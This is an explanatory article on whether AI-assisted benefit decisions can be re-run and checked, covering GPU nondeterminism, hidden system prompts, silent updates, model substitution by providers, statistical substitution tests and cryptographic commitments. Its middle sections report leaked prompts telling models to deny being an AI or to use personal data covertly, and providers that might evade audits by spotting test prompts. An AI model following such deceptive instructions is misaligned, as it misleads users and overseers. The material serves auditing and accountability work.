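He and colleagues also ran one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). They then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones. These give a request the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. With the new kernels, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

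Eighty different texts may express fewer than eighty different decisions. Two letters can refuse the same claim in different words, and a claimant would mind that difference much less than a change from approval to refusal.

### Larger effects in reasoning models

Yuan and colleagues tested whether these differences change the correctness of answers. Using greedy decoding throughout, they ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so have more chances to reach a near-tie.

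The largest effect was in a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, which is almost three problems. The length of its answers also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. In the two models that did not write out long reasoning, accuracy varied by less than two points.

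On MATH500, a larger set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's answers diverged at some point in 99.6% of cases, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point. Comparing texts word for word therefore greatly overstates how often the result changes. An adviser should probably compare the outcomes first, then check whether the reasons differ in a way that matters to the appeal.

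Doing the calculations in FP32 removed most of the variation. On AIME'24, the reasoning model gave identical answers in all twelve set-ups. But on the hardest set of programming problems, about 24% of its answers still diverged somewhere, so higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip but does not prevent every flip. FP32 also roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. The researchers did not test models above 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial models is uncertain.

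### The price of batch invariance

Batch-invariant kernels always add in the same order, even when another order would be faster. Published estimates of the slowdown range from negligible to several times the normal running time, partly because some measure the extra time a job takes and others measure the loss of throughput, meaning work per second. A job that takes 50% longer has a throughput one third lower. The last column of the table converts every figure to extra time.

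| Source | What the figure measures | Reported cost | Extra time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Its original version, as LMSYS cites it | 61.5% slower | 61.5% |
| LMSYS | Time to finish 256 requests on an 8-billion-parameter model in SGLang | 34.35% slower on average | 34% |
| Gond and colleagues | Throughput over 4,096 requests on a model of similar size in SGLang | 24–36% lower | 32–56% |
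| Gond and colleagues | Throughput when one of 11 simultaneous requests needs a repeatable answer | 56% lower | about 125% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Throughput of three much larger models in vLLM, another serving program | up to 74% lower | up to 285% |

The two sets of measurements on long runs in SGLang are close when converted to the same units. The 56% loss comes from a different test, which timed only text generation and had 11 requests running. One request needed repeatability, which forced the other ten through the slow kernels too. People also quote a figure of about 20% for Thinking Machines' kernels, but Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, describe it as the slowdown of matrix multiplication alone.

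The lowest estimate comes from DeepSeek-AI, which designed its kernels for batch invariance. Its technical report on a family of open-weight models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the overhead is negligible when the model generates text. For the attention calculation, which relates each token to earlier ones, DeepSeek wrote two kernels that suit different loads but add numbers in the same order. It also replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication library, which is not batch-invariant. The report gives no percentage for the remaining overhead, but it suggests that much of the overhead elsewhere comes from kernels that nobody has optimised yet.

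### Cheaper ways to get the same answer

Gond and colleagues built LLM-42, which lets an operator use extra computation for repeatability only where it matters. The system generates tokens quickly as usual, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed size, so numbers are always added in the same order. If a recomputed token differs from the original, the system goes back to that point and continues from the recomputed token. Users see only tokens that have passed this check.

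In the test with 11 simultaneous requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second when one request needed a repeatable answer. The normal mode produced 931, and SGLang's deterministic mode produced 415. Even when every request needed repeatability, LLM-42 was faster than the deterministic mode in all but one of the long tests. With LLM-42, a benefits office that uses one server for everything could make its recommendations on claims repeatable without doing the same for routine email drafts.

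CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the ordinary kernels but fixes the batch size. It processes each prompt separately. When generating text, it fills any unused places in a batch of, for example, 256 with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15–324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. The method works best on a busy server. When only one request is active, most of the GPU's computation goes to dummy entries, and batch-invariant kernels were faster once the fixed batch exceeded 64 places.

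Neither method guarantees the same answer on a different type of GPU. This is a serious limitation because an adviser may well have different hardware from the office. Yuan and colleagues offer a partial solution, LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32, using 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, but different GPUs may still add numbers in different orders.

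Cooper and colleagues instead fix the order of operations. Their system, ReproFuse, avoids specialised matrix units, whose rounding varies between GPU generations, and uses basic instructions that follow a common standard. Its matrix multiplications gave bit-for-bit identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU in all seven test cases, and the whole system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. ReproFuse does not cover attention and some other operations, so it doesn't yet guarantee that the complete answer will match.

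An operator who turns on a "deterministic" mode should test it on the model in use. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits under vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations matched every time. With a small Gemma model, all four failed some comparisons in every category. One of vLLM's configurations matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server divided a long prompt differently. A mismatch in the logits does not always change a token, but it means that an exact re-run is no longer guaranteed to produce the same text. The researchers' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, though it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes. They also proved mathematically that its scheduling and memory management do not affect the results.

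### Repeating a run on unmodified software

All these methods try to make the answer independent of the server's conditions. The alternative is to record the conditions and recreate them. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, tested this on standard versions of vLLM and another common program, without turning on any deterministic settings. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as these conditions stayed the same:

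- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the number format the operator used;
- the way the operator divided the model across several GPUs;
- the versions of the software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at each step.

Two physical GPUs of the same type gave identical results, even when different cloud companies hosted them. Changing the number of other requests in the batch often changed the result, but changing their text never did. The contents of one claimant's file therefore did not affect another's answer, although the number of files processed together could.

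Cankaya found only one source of true nondeterminism, atomic additions. Many parallel threads add their results to the same place in memory in whatever order they arrive, so recording the settings isn't enough to reproduce the sum. Some kernels that unpack weights stored as compressed integers use these additions. One compressed version of a model gave varying results with one kernel and identical results with another. This fits He's account that a language model's ordinary calculations usually involve no atomic additions.

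The checker may not need the original type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the program's intermediate results exactly matched those of four GPU types in the feed-forward part of the network. This could help if an appeal takes place after the office has replaced its hardware. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most of the largest models, though Cankaya got identical repeated runs from several of them on real GPUs. The experiments covered only NVIDIA hardware.

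Cankaya is mainly concerned with checking whether countries or companies honour agreements on AI, where a checker can't assume that they keep honest records. If an operator misreports one record in a thousand, re-running a random sample of 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record. Other checks, such as Token-DiFR, tolerate small numerical differences instead of trying to remove them.

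### Who can keep the records

For an office that runs its own model, handling numerical variation is now mostly a matter of keeping extra records or accepting slower running. Recording the batch size adds one whole number per generated token, so a 600-token recommendation needs about 600 extra numbers, which take up very little storage. If the server mixes reading new prompts with generating answers, it must also record each request's stage and length. If the office uses batch-invariant kernels, it doesn't need to record the batch size, but the model runs more slowly.

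An office that buys answers from a commercial service is in a weaker position because it cannot see the batch size or choose the kernels. Setting a seed usually cannot remove this kind of variation, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. The provider would have to keep the records and either release them or re-run the model itself. This seems technically possible, but few customers can insist on it. If nobody logged the batch size for old decisions, it cannot be recovered.

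Records also need to cover details that do not look like settings. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran over two days, up to 37.6% of prompts got different answers on different GPUs, although none would have with a fixed date. They could easily have blamed the hardware. If an adviser re-ran a claim months later, the template would insert a new date, unless the office had recorded the full text of the original prompt.

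### When a system disagrees with itself

Suppose the office uses sampling, and the system approves a particular claim in 70% of runs with fresh seeds. This is a rate for one file, and does not mean that the office approves 70% of all claims. Two independent runs agree if both approve or both refuse:

P(agree) = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

One re-run therefore contradicts the original 42% of the time, even if everyone has followed the rules and nothing has changed. An adviser who gets a different answer has not shown that the office lied about its system. A matching answer is also weak evidence that the decision was stable, since a system that tossed a coin would give the same answer twice half the time.

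If a system approves the same claim at a rate p, two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That probability is 0.82 when the approval rate is 90% and 0.98 when it is 99%. It is 0.58 at both 70% and 30%, so the agreement figure alone does not show which outcome the system favours. The approval rate matters more to a claimant whose first run ended in refusal, because at 70% a fresh run would probably reverse the decision.

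An average across many files can also be misleading. Suppose a system gives the same result in 92% of re-runs. Every file might have a clear majority outcome that appears in about 96% of runs. Or 84% of files might always get the same result, while the other 16% are equally likely to get either of two results. In the second case, about one claimant in six gets an arbitrary decision. An outsider can tell the two cases apart only by running the same files repeatedly.

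### Which answer counts as the decision

The office has issued one result, which is presumably the legal decision until someone overturns it. An exact re-run can confirm that the system produced it. But the decision may then depend on the choice of seed, which is hard to defend. If 70% of seeds lead to approval, an official who tries five has an 83% chance of seeing at least one refusal, and could keep that one and discard the rest. An exact re-run would still confirm the refusal. The office should at least have to fix the seed before it sees any result.

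Greedy decoding avoids the choice of seed, but even if its answer is repeatable, it may not be the most probable outcome. Suppose a model assessing a claim can begin its recommendation with one of four words. The first has a probability of 30% and always leads to refusal. The others have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 20%, and always lead to approval. Sampling approves the claim 70% of the time, while greedy decoding picks the first word, because it is the most probable, and refuses the claim every time.

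A better candidate is the majority result over a fixed number of runs, because it depends much less on luck. If each run has a 70% chance of approval, the majority of five runs approves about 84% of the time, and two separate sets of five reach the same result about 73% of the time. With 25 runs, those figures rise to about 98% and 97%. This takes far more computation than any of the deterministic methods, since the office has to generate 25 recommendations, but that may be acceptable when someone's income depends on the result.

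If the system is equally likely to approve or refuse a file, a majority vote of 25 runs is also equally likely to go either way. The office could decide in advance that an official will judge such files without seeing the system's recommendation, for example whenever fewer than 80% of runs agree.

### How many runs to ask for

The number of runs depends on how precisely the adviser needs to know the rate. For independent runs, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

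margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At an approval rate near 70%, about 81 runs give a margin of 10 percentage points, and 323 runs give a margin of 5. A margin of 1 point takes more than 8,000. An adviser who doesn't know the rate beforehand should plan for 50%, the worst case, which requires 385 runs for a margin of 5 points.

An appeal may not need that much precision. The adviser may only want to show that the system approves this claim more often than it refuses it. If the true approval rate is 70%, around 60 runs have roughly a 90% chance of showing that. Ten runs are too few, because a system that approves the claim half the time could quite easily produce seven approvals out of ten.

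The runs need fresh seeds, but they can give a useful estimate without an exact copy of the office's hardware. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem in BF16, the standard deviation of average accuracy across their set-ups was below one percentage point for all four models. Rounding can easily change a single answer, but the changes largely cancel out over many runs.

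## Hidden instructions, silent updates and substituted models

Repeated runs with fresh seeds show how an office's system treats a claim only if they reach the system the office used. If the office rents its model from a company that runs it on remote servers, neither the adviser nor the office can see everything that shapes the answer:

- **Instructions.** The model's developer, the seller of the finished product and the office can each add text to the system prompt.
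- **Added material.** The software may insert retrieved documents, results from tools such as a database search, and notes that a memory feature saved from earlier conversations.
- **Routing.** The service may send a request to another model, for example when the requested one is busy.
- **Compression.** The company may store the weights with fewer bits each (quantisation), which saves memory and money but slightly changes the outputs.
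- **Updates.** The company can change the model, the prompt or the serving software and keep the same product name.
- **Retirement.** The company can withdraw the model altogether.

An adviser who gets an approval where the office got a refusal cannot tell from the result whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a silent update, a substituted model or just a different random seed.

### How much a hidden instruction can change

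Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters where a model receives information. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, putting this either in the system prompt ("You are talking to…") or in the user's message ("I am…").

In the first experiment, each model described all 50 groups to every kind of user, and a separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative descriptions, then averaged the gaps. In five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the information about the user was in the system prompt. The difference was greatest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and there was practically none in GPT-4o-mini. Claude wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified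 the user as a socialist, but described centrists neutrally when the user mentioned being a socialist.

The second experiment is closer to a benefits decision. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, covering areas such as health care, social services and disaster response. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which for rankings without ties is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

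In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user said they were Black, and A, C, B, D when that information was in the system prompt instead. The patients' details were the same both times. Five of the six pairs kept their order and one reversed, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

In five of the six models, the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than the user's statement did. But when the researchers only hinted at the user's identity through hobbies and values, the larger models showed the opposite pattern. Some of the differences may be ordinary variation, since answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. The study is good evidence that a line in a hidden prompt can reorder a priority list, but weaker evidence that system prompts generally distort rankings more than users' messages do.

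An adviser who pastes the claimant's file into the public chat version of the same model is therefore testing a different system. Asking the office for its prompt may not be enough. Neumann and colleagues point out that each organisation in the supply chain usually sees only the instructions it wrote itself, so an office could hand over its whole prompt in good faith and still leave out the developer's instructions.

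### What leaked prompts contain

Few companies publish their system prompts, so *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined leaked or disclosed ones from 88 commercial products, mostly chatbots and coding assistants. A language model picked out instructions that could protect users or work against them, six trained annotators checked its suggestions, and three experts made the final decisions, labelling an instruction problematic only if they all agreed.

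The final dataset has 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones. An instruction counts more than once if it bears on several issues, such as privacy and honesty. Of the 88 products, 34 had at least one problematic entry. One prompt told the model never to say that it was an AI. Another told it to work the user's personal information into its answers without revealing that it had access to that information. A user could read the resulting answers for months without suspecting either instruction.

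The prompts came from six public collections, whose maintainers extract each prompt from its product several times to check that the model is not inventing it. Of the 88 prompts, 50 had a counterpart for the same product in another collection, but only 22 of those overlapped by more than 70%. The researchers attribute much of the mismatch to different versions and to whether a collection included descriptions of the model's tools. The leaks are probably mostly genuine, but readers cannot tell from them what a product's prompt was on a particular day. The average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in late 2025, so companies have more text to revise.

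Companies keep prompts secret for two main reasons, which Lin and colleagues consider partly legitimate. A published prompt can help attackers write inputs that override it, and it reveals design work that competitors could copy. A benefits office might add that some people would tailor their claims to the instructions. That worry is reasonable for fraud checks but much less so for instructions on how to read the law, because claimants are entitled to know the rules that apply to them. Lin and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could review prompts in confidence. This would address both of the companies' objections, provided the auditors receive the prompt in use.

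### Grok's published prompts

Two incidents involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, show why that condition matters. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt that morning and bypassed its code review. The company promised to introduce stricter checks, monitor Grok around the clock and publish its system prompts on GitHub, a public website for sharing code.

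xAI did publish the prompts. In July, however, Grok started producing antisemitic remarks, and xAI's explanation blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". As Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted, that line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public collection by hand, so someone may simply have forgotten to add it. Whatever the reason, an outsider who had used the published prompt to reproduce Grok's answers that week would have been testing a different system, and the public history gave no sign of this.

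A published prompt is therefore the operator's claim about what it deployed. It is stronger evidence if the software automatically publishes each new version as it goes live, as Willison recommended, or if the operator commits cryptographically to the text in advance.

Outsiders cannot reliably learn a model's hidden instructions by asking it. During the May episode, Grok showed a user what it presented as the altered instruction, but chatbots can invent such text. Willison also reported that a more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, seemed to refuse to reveal its prompt. He later added that this might have been a display fault, and that a prompt another user had extracted might have been the regular version's, found through a web search.

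Other companies disclosed less. As of mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no system prompts disclosed by OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their most advanced systems. Anthropic had published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, but not for its API, which other organisations' software uses to access the model. An office that builds its own system on Claude would probably use the API.

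### The same model name on different services

Two services offering a model under the same name can give different results for an identical prompt. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared other providers' versions with its own. Its check, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends each provider the same conversations, then compares why the model stopped writing and what it sent to external tools, such as a search engine. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some providers' versions reached only 61–72% similarity to Moonshot's own, but describes the measure as coarse.

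These figures don't show that the providers cheated. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark results users reported for a later version, K2 Thinking, to the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by enforcing the temperature and a related setting in its own API. Chat templates, which arrange a conversation into the format a model expects, can also cause problems if they are outdated. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people who run Kimi K2 on vLLM to use copies of the model with Moonshot's updated templates. But Moonshot also found subtler differences between its own service and others', and after testing many providers it concluded that they were widespread.

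A company can also damage its own model without noticing. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug in its serving software that had gone undetected for weeks, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The bug systematically prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code.

The toy customer-service assistant from earlier shows how such a bug could affect a decision. At temperature 1, it looked up the order 63.7% of the time and denied the request 1.9% of the time. If a bug excludes the lookup, which is the most likely option, the other three share all the probability, and the chance of a denial rises to 1.9 / 36.3, or about 5.2%. The weights, prompt and settings are unchanged, so an office could list them all truthfully and still be unable to explain why it refused so many claims.

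Some providers, mainly resellers, also substitute models deliberately. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), cited in Zhang, Zhang and Qin's *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), studied "shadow APIs" that resell access to well-known models. About 46% of the endpoints (the addresses where software sends requests) failed a check of the model's identity. One that claimed to offer GPT-5 seemed to be running GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

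### Four ways to test for a change

Outsiders can look for such changes by analysing a service's answers. Each test below assumes that the service is honest or unchanged (the null hypothesis) and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. The oldest, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, is a two-sample test on returned text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that test and try to defeat it in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities that some services return with their text in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write in *API-TAIL*. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for random numbers and strings in a method called IRIS.

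| Test | Null hypothesis | Requests to the service | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | The service's text follows the same distribution as text from a trusted copy of the model | 250 (25 prompts, 10 times each) | AUC of 0.67 on a set of mostly small changes |
| Log-probability tracking | The probabilities for the first token follow the same distribution at two times | 10 at each time | AUC of 0.915 on the same set |
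| API-TAIL | The advertised model wrote every answer, under some legitimate settings | 200 | At least 69% in 13 of 16 set-ups, with 10% of answers substituted |
| IRIS | The advertised model answers every request | 80 | 85% on average with 30% of answers substituted, leaving out the hardest pairs of models |

The AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last two rows show the share of dishonest services that the test catches. The researchers tested different kinds of change, so the table cannot be used to rank all four methods.

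**The two-sample test.** The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy, then measures the similarity k of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. If x and x′ are answers from the service, and y and y′ are answers from the copy, the test computes:

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

D is close to zero if answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. To decide whether D is too large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D each time. If the original D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

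This method works well when a provider replaces the model on every request. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on six sizes of the Qwen3 model, it reached an AUC of 0.993 with eight answers. It is much weaker against subtle changes. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, it detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. With larger models, a provider that used the compressed version for only a fifth of requests was caught about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate.

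The test also assumes both sides use the same sampling settings. If the service uses a different temperature, its answers will follow a different distribution even if the model is correct. Different serving software can have a similar effect, and Cai and colleagues note that the distance can be quite large even for a reputable provider running the correct model.

**Log-probability tracking.** Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the logarithms of the most likely candidates' probabilities. These numbers fluctuate with the server's load, so they average them for each candidate token over several requests. They then compute the average difference between two periods and test it with the same shuffling procedure. Small changes to a model show up in these probabilities long before they alter many words, and the method could detect a single step of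 further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, but could not confirm the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers found no change in 19 OpenAI endpoints, while 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. Public weights do not guarantee a stable service, because each provider chooses its own compression and software.

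This test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider had made a superficial change to how it split text into tokens. The test also requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned.

**API-TAIL.** Mei and colleagues try to allow for honest differences in advance. The auditor runs the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties for repetition and levels of compression, and one with a default system prompt. The null hypothesis is that at least one legitimate configuration explains the service's answers. Each answer gets a score:

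z = Σ (surprise of each token − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of the surprise)

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gives it. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores are centred on zero, because an unusual temperature setting tends to shift all the scores together. A substitute model leaves a few answers with high scores at any temperature, so the auditor counts the scores above 3. In one of the four set-ups, the auditor flagged a service if more than 7 of 200 answers scored above 3. If the provider used a substitute for 10% of requests, the substitute would have written about 20 of the 200 answers.

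The method rarely flagged honest providers with ordinary settings, with false-alarm rates of at most 6.9% across 26 endpoints. But when the researchers left repetition penalties out of their legitimate configurations, the model developer's own service failed 27% of the time. A provider that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This is a serious problem for testing a benefits office's system, which will nearly always have its own prompt. The auditor would need to obtain that prompt and include it among the legitimate configurations.

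The test can also miss a substitute that is closely related to the advertised model. When the substitute was the previous release from the developer's own platform, and users got long answers with default settings, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests.

**IRIS.** Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and each has its own habits. Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to recognise answers that are unusual for the advertised model, then count how many a service returns. From this count they can estimate the substituted share of requests:

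share = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f is the fraction of the service's answers that are unusual, a is the same fraction for the genuine model, and q is the fraction for the substitute. Suppose a is 2%, q is 62%, and 16 of 80 answers from the service are unusual, so f is 20%. The estimated share is then 18 / 60, or 30%.

The 85% detection rate covers 218 of 272 pairs of models, because the researchers set aside 54 that were too hard to tell apart, many of them closely related. The false-alarm rate was 1.7% when the service and the reference were the same endpoint. But when the researchers compared different providers of one open-weight model, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attributed this to real differences in compression and in the programs that carry out the calculations. A reader could easily mistake such a result for proof that a provider had swapped the model.

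### What an outsider can do with a failed test

A failed test is a reason to question the provider rather than accuse it, because a different temperature, an extra system prompt, new hardware or a harmless update could explain the result. The provider's honesty may matter less to a claimant than to a paying customer. If an update turned approvals into refusals, the claimant needs to know, even if the update was legitimate.

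Passing a test is also limited evidence, because a dishonest provider could recognise the auditor's prompts and use the advertised model only for those. Requests for random digits or for one token after the letter "x" would be fairly easy to spot. API-TAIL's prompts are harder to spot because they are ordinary conversations, coding tasks and mathematics problems.

All four tests need something to compare against. API-TAIL requires the weights, so it works only for open-weight models, and the two-sample test and IRIS need a source that the auditor trusts. Log-probability tracking needs only earlier measurements of the same service, but they must predate the disputed decision, so an adviser who first hears of a case after the refusal is too late to take them.

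The 37 suspected changes amount to about 0.86 per endpoint per year. If they occurred at a steady rate, the chance of at least one during a six-month appeal would be 1 − e^(−0.43), or about 35%. This is only a rough guide, because the rate varied widely between providers. An ombudsman or a group of advice charities could monitor the services that public offices use at very little cost. They could also ask each office to put a few invented claims through its complete system every week, which would reveal changes in the prompt and document search as well as in the model.

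### When the model no longer exists

Services often let customers request a fixed version of a model, which protects them from some updates until the company withdraws that version. Platformer reported in 2025 that researchers were questioning AI companies' growing habit of removing old models without notice. It gave the example of Google, which had replaced one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with another that wrote better code but seemed worse at other tasks to some early testers.

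Suppose the office's supplier withdraws a model four months after it recommended refusing the claim. Nobody can then repeat the run exactly unless someone has kept the weights. Repeated runs on the replacement model show how that model treats the file. If it approves the claim in 195 of 200 runs, the adviser has a reason to ask for a new decision, but cannot show that the original refusal was a fluke, because the old model might have refused consistently.

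In the case behind the Houston ruling, the court sided with the air traffic controllers whose urine samples no longer existed, but a tribunal might not treat deleted weights the same way. A human referee can still read the claimant's file, whereas nobody could judge the controllers' samples without a test. The fairest remedy may be for an official to decide the claim again without seeing the old recommendation. This would settle one person's entitlement, but a group of claimants who suspect that the old model treated them worse than others would need the model itself.

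In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a later re-run possible in principle, but the promise does not oblige the company to run the models for a claimant, and an exact re-run requires more than the weights.

Open-weight models are a more direct solution because anyone can keep a copy. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had released the weights of their leading models by mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. An office that uses such a model could store the weights, serving software and complete prompts until the last appeal deadline has passed. If the office rents the model from a provider, the public weights may not match the compressed version that processed the claim. The office should therefore ask the provider for a copy of that version while it is still in use.

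## Checking a run without publishing the model's weights

A company that sells access to a secret model will not give a copy to every claimant's adviser. The judge in the Houston case thought a court could protect the vendor's secrets or the teachers' right to verify their scores, but not both. In the same year, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that an office could often protect both. It proposed that authorities use cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to prove procedural regularity, which means that an office applies an announced set of rules consistently in each case.

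A commitment works like a sealed envelope that the office leaves in public. In a simple version, the office joins a file to a long random number, the opening key, and puts both through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length:

commitment = H(opening key, file)

The office publishes the string on a known date, for example in an official gazette. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but if the office later reveals the file and the key, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the file has not changed. The key matters when the content is easy to guess, because without it a neighbour could hash "claim refused" and "claim approved" and see which result matched the published string.

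An office could still commit to meaningless data or lose the file. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what it was, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can expose such a problem earlier.

### The refused claim, step by step

For the invented benefits office, the protocol would work roughly like this:

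1. Before it accepts claims, the office publishes commitment A to its whole decision rule: the weights, the system prompt, the settings, the software, and the statutes and rulings that the software searches. It also commits to a secret random number.
2. The claimant writes a number of their own on the form. The office computes the seed from its secret number, the claimant's number and the claim's reference number.
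3. The system runs. The office publishes commitment B to the claimant's file and commitment C to the recommendation.
4. The office gives the claimant a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the file in B with that seed, produces the recommendation in C. It also hands over the opening keys for B and C.

The claimant can now open B and see whether the medical certificate was in the file. The weights, the prompt and other people's files stay secret. Claimants can compare their copies of A to confirm that the office used the same rule for all of them. If one of them appeals, the tribunal can order the office to open A in private.

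Because neither side alone controls the seed in step 2, an official cannot try several seeds and keep one that produces a refusal. The official could still try small changes to the file's layout until the model refused, so the rule in A should also fix how the software assembles its input.

Kroll and colleagues applied the idea to the US diversity visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw, and programming errors made the 2012 results incorrect. Commitments and a recorded seed would make the draw repeatable without publishing the applicants' names. But they would not easily show that every entry belonged to a real applicant, so an insider could give a fake entry's place to a friend. The benefits protocol has a similar weakness, since a proof about the file in B does not show that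 the facts in the file are true.

Machine learning complicates the scheme because no person writes the rule, so nobody can check it against a specification the way engineers check ordinary code. But once training ends, the weights are a fixed file, and an office can commit to them as it would to any other file. Updating the weights would require a new commitment, which would make the update visible.

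The difficult part is step 4. Proving a language model's computation was far too expensive until recently, so researchers also developed cheaper checks.

### Scoring each token against a shared seed

Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, tolerates the rounding differences that spoil exact re-runs. It uses a sampling method common in serving software, which gives the same probabilities as the single random draw described earlier. The software uses the seed to generate one random number g for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total:

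total = logit + T × g

The checker uses the same seed and therefore gets the same values of g. The score for each position is then:

score = total of the checker's preferred token − total of the token in the office's text

If the two tokens match, the score is zero. Suppose the toy customer-service assistant runs at temperature 1, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.20 for looking up the order, 1.34 for escalating, −0.30 for asking and 0.50 for denying. The totals are 2.70, 2.69, 0.70 and −0.50, so the checker expects a lookup. A recorded escalation would score 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, while a recorded denial would score 3.20, which is much more suspicious.

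The checker feeds the office's finished text through the model in one pass instead of generating a new answer. This often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. The checker scores each token based on the office's text before it, so the rest of the text can still be compared after an early difference.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the hardest of the three to check, the method detected compression of the weights to 4 bits with an AUC of 0.9993 from 300 tokens. If false alarms are limited to 1% of cases, the equivalent figure is 0.977, and detection becomes almost certain at about 1,000 tokens. Smaller changes take more text to detect. On the same model, a few thousand tokens were enough to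 detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the hardware matched, but when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types, the standard score could not reliably detect it even with 10,000 tokens.

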